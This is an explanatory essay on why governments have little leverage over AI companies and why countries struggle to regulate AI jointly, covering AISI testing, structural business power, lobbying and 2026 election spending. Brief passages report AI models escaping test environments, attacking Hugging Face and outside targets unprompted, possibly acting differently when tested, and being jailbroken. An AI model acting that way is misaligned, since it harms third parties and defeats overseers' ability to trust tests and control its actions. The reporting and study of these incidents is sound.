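# Why governments have limited leverage over AI companies, and why countries struggle to regulate AI together

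## The argument that those who could regulate AI have the least reason to

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) when they set binding rules on how companies build, test, release or use it. Few such rules exist so far. The European Union adopted a general AI law in 2024 and China has laws of its own, but most countries rely on guidelines, voluntary commitments and the laws they already had. Even fewer binding rules exist between countries. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, describes international efforts in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) as "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding".

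Chesterman had offered an explanation three years earlier in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023), an essay for the online forum Just Security. He argued that governments are weak relative to the AI industry, that each country fears strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere, and that international bodies handle shared problems badly. These points were not new. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) had already warned that countries might slow or forgo regulation to stay competitive, and Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman made a similar argument about a handful of powerful companies and two rival superpowers in *The AI power paradox* (2023). Chesterman's version is the most compact and therefore the easiest to examine point by point.

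### The concepts the argument needs

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse lists the American companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold for their size or the computation behind them, so the frontier moves as the technology advances and any list of developers dates quickly. The United States and China are the main host countries, meaning the countries where frontier developers are based. A middle power is a country with a sizeable market or regional influence but no frontier developer of its own.

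A language model acquires its abilities during training. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training program gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Bremmer and Suleyman put OpenAI's first large language model, from 2018, at 117 million parameters and GPT-4, five years later, at probably more than a trillion. They estimate that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. To do that much arithmetic in a useful time, developers run thousands of specialised chips together in data centres. The chips and data centres are usually called "compute".

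Compute makes AI both harder and easier to regulate. It costs so much that few companies, and almost no universities, can train a frontier model. But chips are physical, so a government can inspect or withhold them far more easily than software.

In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that slows down to make its model safer puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. Chesterman worries that states face the same problem, because a country that regulates AI strictly would put itself at a disadvantage while others shared the benefit.

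Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with looser rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the problems that are harder for countries to address without strong international coordination. Even if no company moves, a government that expects companies to leave may soften a rule in advance. Companies make use of this expectation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI may be right, but it is not neutral, since it would have to obey the rules.

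### The argument of 2023, step by step

Chesterman begins by noting that developers released more powerful products ever faster and cut or sidelined their safety teams, even as companies and governments spent years endorsing principles for AI. He looks for the causes of this contradiction in companies, states and the international system.

He argues that power has shifted from public to private hands. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI in 2021, and Google spent that much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades before. When companies do the research, discoveries reach the market sooner and the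 pressure to make money grows. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and announced a "capped-profit" structure a little over three years later so that it could spend more on compute and staff.

These figures compare the research done by companies and universities, but they don't measure how much authority governments have over companies. Drug companies, for example, develop most new drugs but still need a regulator's permission to sell them.

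States worry more about regulating too much than too little. Chesterman found mostly nudges, soft norms or inaction outside the European Union, apart from occasional interventions by the Chinese government. He thinks this restraint is rational for a small country, because it will have to live with other countries' rules anyway. Larger countries risk driving innovation away if they regulate and exposing their people to harm if they don't. They also face the timing dilemma that David Collingridge described half a century ago, in which a technology is easy to control before anyone knows its harms but hard to control afterwards.

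He finds it telling that no major jurisdiction has banned work on general AI, even though some researchers call it an existential threat. He suggests that the threat may not seem immediate, or that a ban may merely push the research elsewhere. Better evidence might lead a government to act if it currently sees no immediate threat, but a government that expects to lose the research to a rival might hold back however good the evidence became.

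Countries that won't regulate AI alone could act together, but Chesterman points to climate change as a shared problem that global processes have failed to manage. AI brings a further difficulty because international organisations have states as members and often resist giving companies a direct role, which excludes the dominant actors in AI. Chesterman previously proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he concedes that the barriers to it are enormous.

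He concludes from this that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and that those with the most to gain from regulation are the least able to bring it about. Leverage here is the ability to change what another party does, by penalizing it or withholding something it needs. Having an interest in regulation can mean either standing to suffer without it or having a reason to push for it. A government may well have little reason of its own to act even when its population stands to suffer.

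Chesterman's sentence also doesn't specify who belongs to each group. He goes on to discuss companies and then states, and writes that states have the tools to regulate. This fits poorly with his description, earlier in the same essay, of states as weak relative to industry.

### How Chesterman restated it

In January 2026 Chesterman published two versions of the argument. A book chapter, also titled *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2026), keeps the original conclusion; Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise it in nearly the same words as the 2023 essay. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in the *American Journal of International Law*, instead places the tragedy between companies and users. Users have an interest in restraint but no leverage to secure it, and the technology companies that do have leverage have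 no interest in limiting themselves if doing so reduces their profit. Chesterman had used this wording in a preprint of May 2025, and in the journal he cites the book chapter to support it, so he evidently regards the two formulations as the same idea.

Leaving governments out of the claim makes it easier to defend but less informative, since individual customers have little leverage over most large industries. It also changes the remedies. Chesterman considers organised users, breaking up companies that are too big to regulate, and even nationalisation, citing the British government's takeover of the East India Company in 1858 as a precedent. Only a very powerful state could break up or nationalise a frontier developer. He attributes the absence of such moves to little appetite for confrontation, fear of falling behind rivals, and politicians' need to win elections, none of which is a lack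 of power.

By October 2026 Chesterman had conceded that outright. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, he writes that states retain formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. He now thinks the barrier is that this authority no longer matches where the important decisions are made. Private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A few of them, in a few countries, control the compute, cloud services and models.

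Some of his examples support the argument and others count against it. Through export controls on advanced chips, the United States has shown that it can restrict access to the compute that frontier systems require. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also put controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept the controls on chips. In mid-2026 the same administration, worried about cybersecurity, provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but made it voluntary.

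### Who has leverage and who has an interest

The table below sets out what Chesterman wrote about each actor in 2023 or what his argument implies. He did not draw up the table himself, and the cells marked "inference" go beyond what he wrote then.

| Actor | Leverage | Interest in regulating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | High: they dominate research and release products with minimal constraint | Low: every incentive to release stronger models with few guardrails, though some hope for rules that burden competitors |
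| United States | High: chip export controls, antitrust suits. Inference: more than any other state, as host to most frontier developers | Low, except in an arms race with a rival |
| China | High: broke up large technology companies between 2020 and 2023 | Inference: mixed, since it intervenes and legislates but also competes with the United States |
| European Union | Considerable: large enough to impose tough controls | Inference: high, from its AI law and its special duties for the largest platforms |
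| Middle powers | Inference: limited, as they have a market to offer but host no frontier developer | Inference: moderate, with people exposed to harm and a fear of losing innovation |
| Poorer states | Inference: very low, as takers of other countries' rules | Inference: uncertain |
| Users | Inference: very low (Chesterman made this explicit in *Silicon Sovereigns*) | Inference: high (likewise) |

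The top and bottom rows fit the tragedy well, and so does the United States. China and the European Union do not, because Chesterman himself names them as large enough or single-minded enough to impose tough controls. The claim therefore fails as a general law about leverage and interest, though it does better as a claim about the United States and the companies it hosts.

A defender could reply that European leverage is limited. Risse argues that the European Union can make companies adapt their products to keep access to its market, but that most frontier training happens elsewhere and European leverage over the training process is "partial at best". He judges by human rights rather than the control of frontier AI, but the distinction between governing what companies sell and governing what they build applies to both.

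The table's row on poorer states seems the least reliable, because there is little evidence about them and what exists weighs against the simple version of the argument.

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman notes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on its uses and being left behind. A country that lacks leverage over AI companies may therefore not want much regulation.

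Saeri and colleagues provide a partial outside check on this argument. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the vulnerability of users and the affected public at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but rated the affected public's responsibility for addressing most risks at only 2 or 3. They gave developers of general-purpose AI, and governments, regulators and standards bodies, a 4 or 5 for responsibility.

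This resembles Chesterman's mismatch but supports it less than it appears to. The responsibility score combines what an actor can do, what it ought to do and what harm it causes. The study also puts all governments in one category, so its results don't distinguish the US government from that of a small state with no AI industry. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same gap exists in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is exposed to risks that engineers and regulators control. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability bridge the gap in those industries. Such a mismatch is therefore quite ordinary, and the open question is why governments have done so little to bridge it for AI.

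### Means, will and coordination

Chesterman's essays contain three answers to that, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that governments could not make a frontier developer change course if they tried. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned by those of the technology companies. If a government had clearly imposed a burdensome requirement on a frontier developer and the company had complied, that would be strong evidence against this claim. It would be weaker evidence against a milder version, in which governments can give orders but lack the staff and information to know which orders to give.

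Another explanation is that governments have the power to regulate AI but choose not to use it, because they want the growth, the investment or the military advantage. The AI Diffusion Rule seems to be an example, since one administration adopted it and the next dropped it despite having much the same powers. A government that is waiting for better information can look the same from outside, but it should act once the information arrives.

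The remaining explanation is that governments lack coordination, and each would accept strict rules if it could count on the others to do the same. If the United States, for example, would still refuse strict rules after China had adopted equally strict ones, the obstacle is unwillingness, and a better treaty would not remove it. Not every country that stays out of a common regime does so to profit from the efforts of others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost sovereignty, less room to experiment with rules and drawn-out negotiations among the drawbacks of coordination, and a government might reasonably decide not to accept them.

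## What AI companies have that regulators lack: money, compute, staff and information

The claim that governments could not control a frontier developer even if they tried depends largely on companies having more resources. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have vastly more information, money and technical skill than the agencies that would regulate them. They are right that companies have more, but several of their figures are weak evidence. Lacking money is also a very different problem for a regulator from lacking information.

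### Money and compute

Wilkinson and colleagues put the 2026 capital spending of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at $527 billion, citing a Goldman Sachs article from December 2025. That figure already looks low. When they reported their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to spend a combined $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

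One of the best-funded public bodies is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029/30. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives a figure of £360 million, which must therefore cover several years. It puts the 2026 funding of the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at about $10 million. At the article's exchange rate, the four companies plan to spend the equivalent of AISI's annual budget about every hour and CAISI's about every seven minutes.

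Some of the other comparisons in the Chatham House paper are less well supported. It gives no source for its claim that the European Union's AI law allocates €1 billion to enforcement and implementation. That sum would also cover the whole law, which applies to far more than the general-purpose models that the EU AI Office supervises. Nor does the paper give a source for its claim that £100 million, the UK's original two-year commitment to AISI, is less than a major laboratory spends in a week. A company would have to spend over £5 billion a year for that to be true. The hyperscalers clearly do, but a smaller developer may not have done so in 2023. The paper's projection that a single training run could require $100 billion cites an April 2023 Wired article headlined "OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over", an unlikely source for such a projection.

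Even the sound figures are not directly comparable, because capital spending pays for data centres that serve many customers, whereas AISI pays people to test models that others have built. According to DSIT's annual report (2026), AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models on its budget, and The Star reports that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. CAISI's budget is harder to explain, because the United States hosts most frontier developers yet gives CAISI roughly an eighth of what the UK gives AISI. Other American agencies may also test models, but a government that wanted a larger centre could easily pay for one, so money is short mostly because governments choose not to spend more.

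Compute is a harder constraint, but it affects fewer activities. Its cost has helped to keep research concentrated in industry since 2022, the last year in Chesterman's figures. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that regulators also lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models independently. But testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one, and governments do have some, such as the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Isambard-AI would not be powerful enough to build a rival frontier model, or to repeat a company's training run to check what the company reported about it. Compute limits testing less than access to the model does, because the developer can decline to share it.

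### Staff

By mid-2026 AISI had just over 100 technical staff. The Star reports that those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times that maximum, and at that rate AISI's whole annual budget would pay for only about 40 people.

AISI's ability to recruit suggests that pay isn't the only thing that attracts staff. Its employees include people who previously worked at OpenAI, Google and the British intelligence agencies, and some describe their time there as a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found the institute and now chairs it, sold his early stake in Anthropic when he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. A government that depends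 on financial sacrifices like his can assemble a good team of a hundred, but it would have more trouble staffing several agencies or keeping people after their tour of duty.

Experts also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic.

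Staff moves between industry and government have benefits too. A regulator with nobody from the industry would have little idea what to look for, and a company that hires former officials may better understand a government's concerns. But only the company can pay market rates for people with either kind of knowledge.

### What a regulator needs to know

Suppose a government wanted to forbid the release of any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. To write the rule, officials would need a way to measure that ability, a view on what level is dangerous, and some idea of how well available safeguards work and what they cost. To detect violations, they would have to know that the model exists, test it, confirm that the version on sale is the one they tested, and hear about any incidents.

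Outsiders can find out some of this information themselves. AISI, for instance, tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Results like this help officials decide where to set a threshold.

Other information is available only to the developer. Wilkinson and colleagues list training data, model architecture and safety test results, all of which companies treat as proprietary. Companies can also keep a model's existence secret. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* points out that they use their best models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, the think tank observes, the restriction would not have stopped foreign employees from using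 a stronger, unannounced successor. The successor is hypothetical, but the rule does have a gap, because officials can't name a model in an order if they don't know about it.

How much an outside evaluator can learn depends on the access the developer grants. Without access, officials have only the developer's own reports and leaks. Once a company releases a model, anyone can question it, and people do find faults this way. Academics in Italy, for example, used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions. But by then the public can use the model too. Testers also can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or has it behind a safeguard that somebody will eventually get past.

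Deeper access can resolve that ambiguity. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested it with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that its victims rely on. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task without being asked. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. An outsider could hardly have obtained these figures from the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests.

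AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models, so they can't easily tell whether a model behaves well in general or has only learned to do well on tests like theirs. They are also studying whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them, which would make test results a poor guide to how the models will behave with customers.

### Voluntary testing in the UK and Claude Mythos 5.1

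AISI has no legal power to demand any of this access. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

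AISI relies instead on voluntary agreements with the main developers, which usually let it test models before release. Its staff attack a model and report the weaknesses they find to the company, which tries to fix them. In spring 2026, AISI staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This expert testing gives companies a reason to take part even though no law requires it.

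The arrangement seemed to be working when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, which did not include AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, following the Financial Times, described this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI's director,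 Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested Astra before its release.

Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. At the launch, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

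Three weeks later, a request of this kind came to light. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

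A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it probably applied to Mythos 5.1 too, but nobody has confirmed the link. AISI's early access to Astra suggests that the policy either had exceptions or allowed foreign testing once the Americans had finished. The second possibility would fit the executive order on AI from earlier in the summer, which, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, provides for a voluntary preview by the US government before any other trusted partner sees a model.

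The interruption was short. In early October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) quotes his warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A week later the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), without immediate comment from the companies or Trump's spokespeople.

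In this episode, Anthropic appears to have been deferring to its own government rather than defying the UK, which never ordered it to do anything. A request from the American government seems to have been enough, with no statute behind it. The episode is therefore good evidence that the UK has little leverage over American developers, but it is also evidence against the broader claim that governments are weak.

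Other governments without a frontier developer are in a similar position to the UK. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, waited about five months to test Mythos but only about a week to test Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The companies seem to have caused the difference, since the agency was the same. In July Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told Yoo (2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*) that the American restrictions of June had unsettled national institutes. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information before taking such steps again.

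CAISI also depends on developers' consent. Developers have signed agreements that let it evaluate models before deployment, but the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation still described the American regime as voluntary and developer-led in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). However, a company has much more to fear from refusing its own government, which can restrict its exports.

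### Whether regulators need to know as much as companies do

Most regulators know less than the firms they oversee. A drug company runs the trials of its own product, a bank knows its loans better than its supervisor does, and an aircraft maker understands its designs better than the aviation authority does. Governments cope by making the firm produce the evidence. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has submitted its trial data, and inspectors can visit the trial sites and compare the data with the original records. Banks must file regular reports and pay outside auditors to check their accounts. For this to work, a regulator needs the power to demand information, enough skilled people to judge it, and penalties that deter lying.

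On this view, AISI's main problem is its lack of legal powers, and a legislature could fix that without hiring thousands of engineers. The European Union can already demand information from developers under its AI law. The Trump administration has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but it moved slightly in this direction in October 2026, when its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

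Disclosure has failed in these same industries, so the reply is only partly convincing. Boeing employees withheld information about the 737 MAX's flight-control software from the US aviation regulator, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Bank supervisors received many reports before the 2008 financial crisis and still misjudged the danger. Disclosure duties reduce a regulator's need for skilled staff but do not remove it, because the regulator still needs enough expertise to notice when an answer is incomplete.

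A medicines regulator also knows what to ask for. Clinical trials follow settled methods, and a trial of a thousand patients gives a reasonable idea of how a drug will affect the next thousand. Nobody, including the companies that build AI models, has an equally reliable method for testing them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the limits of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. ITPro reports that Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped testing environments and breached outside organisations.

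A developer may know only somewhat more than a good outside tester about how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, and AISI regularly finds weaknesses that the companies missed. But the developer knows nearly everything about what it has done itself, such as which models it runs internally and what its own tests found, while outsiders know very little. Disclosure rules can give a regulator the company's records, but not an understanding of the model that the company itself lacks.

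After the Hugging Face attack, Onwurah asked the British government what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A government could address these concerns by requiring developers to report incidents promptly and run risky tests in secure environments, even when neither it nor the developers can predict what a model will do.

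## How companies turn governments' dependence into influence over the rules

Few governments require incident reports from AI companies. A lack of resources can't fully explain this, because a government doesn't need to match the companies' money or expertise to require reports. Companies may also influence what governments want to do. Governments depend on companies' investment, which can make officials cautious about regulating before any company complains. Companies and their owners also lobby and pay for election campaigns, and some have threatened to leave a country or keep products out of it.

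### Influence without lobbying

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and *The Market as Prison* (1982) how companies can influence a government without asking it for anything. In a market economy, private companies decide where to build, whom to hire and how much to produce. A government can forbid them to do many things but can't order them to invest. If companies expect a new rule to reduce their profits, some will invest less, unemployment will rise, and voters will blame the politicians in office. Politicians know this, so they soften or drop the rule in advance. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment follows automatically as each company looks after its own business, without anyone having to make a threat. Political scientists call this influence the structural power of business.

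AI investment is now large enough for American politicians to worry about losing it. The $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend in 2026 is more than 2 per cent of what the American economy produces in a year. Economic growth depends on how much investment rises from one year to the next, and the four companies planned to spend about $315 billion more than in 2025. If all that increase went on American goods and labour, it would add about one percentage point to growth.

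The true contribution is smaller, because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips and servers come from Taiwan and elsewhere. Economists subtract imports when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), so an imported server counts as investment but adds nothing to the total. The same problem affects a widely repeated calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of American GDP but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025. Furman cautioned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

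Lindblom's argument depends more on what politicians believe about data centres' contribution to the economy than on its exact size. A president who thinks the economy depends on data centres has a reason not to frighten the companies that build them, even if their contribution is smaller once imports are subtracted.

But the argument also assumes that regulation would reduce investment, which depends on the rule. Reporting incidents or admitting inspectors would cost these companies a tiny fraction of what they spend on data centres. A limit on the compute used for training would be far more serious, because it could leave expensive data centres underused. If fear of losing investment were the main obstacle, one would expect governments to adopt the cheap rules and avoid the expensive ones, but by the autumn of 2026 the US Congress had passed neither kind.

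Other political scientists have objected that business doesn't always get its way. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies get their way most often on issues most voters ignore, such as the rules for corporate takeovers. Once voters care about an issue, a politician may gain more by defying business than by pleasing it.

AI has become a prominent political issue in the United States. In an exit poll from the November 2026 elections, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict the building of data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Democratic candidates in Texas and Ohio, where many data centres are being built, campaigned on voters' unease about them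 and beat Republican incumbents. In these races, some voters seem to have punished politicians for attracting investment, whereas Lindblom expected politicians to court it because voters would punish them for losing it.

### Setting the terms for everyone else

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, used "structural power" in a wider sense. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished the power to make someone do a particular thing from structural power, which is the power to shape the framework in which others have to act. She looked for structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge.

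AI companies' influence is clearest over knowledge, because they decide what research to do and how much of it to publish. For example, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, hardware and training method secret.

Companies have also shaped the form of regulation. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that listed dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the safeguards it would add if they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own versions. In 2025, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and a California law, SB 53, both made such safety frameworks a central duty for the largest developers. Adopting the companies' existing format lets officials hold them to promises that were previously voluntary, but each company still has a good deal of say over which dangers to count and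 when a model has become too dangerous.

Strange's idea of structural power applies to governments as well. She spent much of the 1980s arguing that the United States had more of it than people thought. Today the country can restrict the supply of chips and shut a company out of the dollar-based banking system. Singh and Reuel add that a state that controls the grid could cut off a data centre's electricity, or threaten to. They object to treating states and AI companies purely as rivals, because governments also subsidise companies and companies supply governments with military and surveillance technology. A government that depends on a company for this technology may be reluctant to confront it, but the company has just as much reason to avoid a confrontation.

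### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that digital companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, about a third more than two years before. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta spent more than $24 million. The European total and Meta's figure cover lobbying on every issue, including privacy and advertising, not just AI, and none of these figures measures whether the lobbying worked.

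In September 2022, while European officials were negotiating the EU's AI law, OpenAI sent them a paper that Time magazine later obtained. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, even though people could use it in high-risk ways. Under the final law, general-purpose models don't count as high-risk by default, although their developers have separate duties. This matches what OpenAI asked for on this point, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference by itself.

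A better documented case came in the last weeks of the same negotiations. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies can build products on. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should instead follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France hoped that Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Both companies had argued against strict rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

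The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and put stricter ones on the most powerful, but it gave developers of open-source models some exemptions. Mistral was less than a year old and could not have outspent Google or Microsoft on lobbying, but it had influence because the French government wanted it to succeed. This is closer to Lindblom's mechanism than to buying access. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

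Determined lobbyists in Washington can block or dilute a bill much more easily than they can get one passed, as NDTV Profit points out. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and escape a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. They relied mainly on super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation and opposed a patchwork of state laws, while Public First wanted stricter rules. The table gives NDTV Profit's figures for spending and results. Its descriptions of the donors come from NDTV Profit and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into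 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
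| On Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future treated this as a victory, and it may have been one, but Public First had spent nearly twice as much on the other side, so the bigger spender lost. Two other sponsors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

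Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it gave much of its money to candidates who would probably have won anyway. In spring, for instance, it backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who were already favourites for their party's nomination according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC in upcoming primaries*. It did worse when it took risks. UA.News reports in *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* that committees in or close to its network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a heavily Republican state, although the national swing to the Democrats would have hurt her regardless.

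Both networks spent most of their money early. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept's explanation is that they held back once they saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Leading the Future gave a different reason, which would produce the same spending pattern. It said that money goes further in primaries, where it can make candidates better known and shape their views on AI.

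Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee that the candidate will agree with the funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. He later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the group, thinks it was really trying to frighten legislators, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If so, election results wouldn't show whether it succeeded, because a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to introduce a bill, and there would be no record of that decision.

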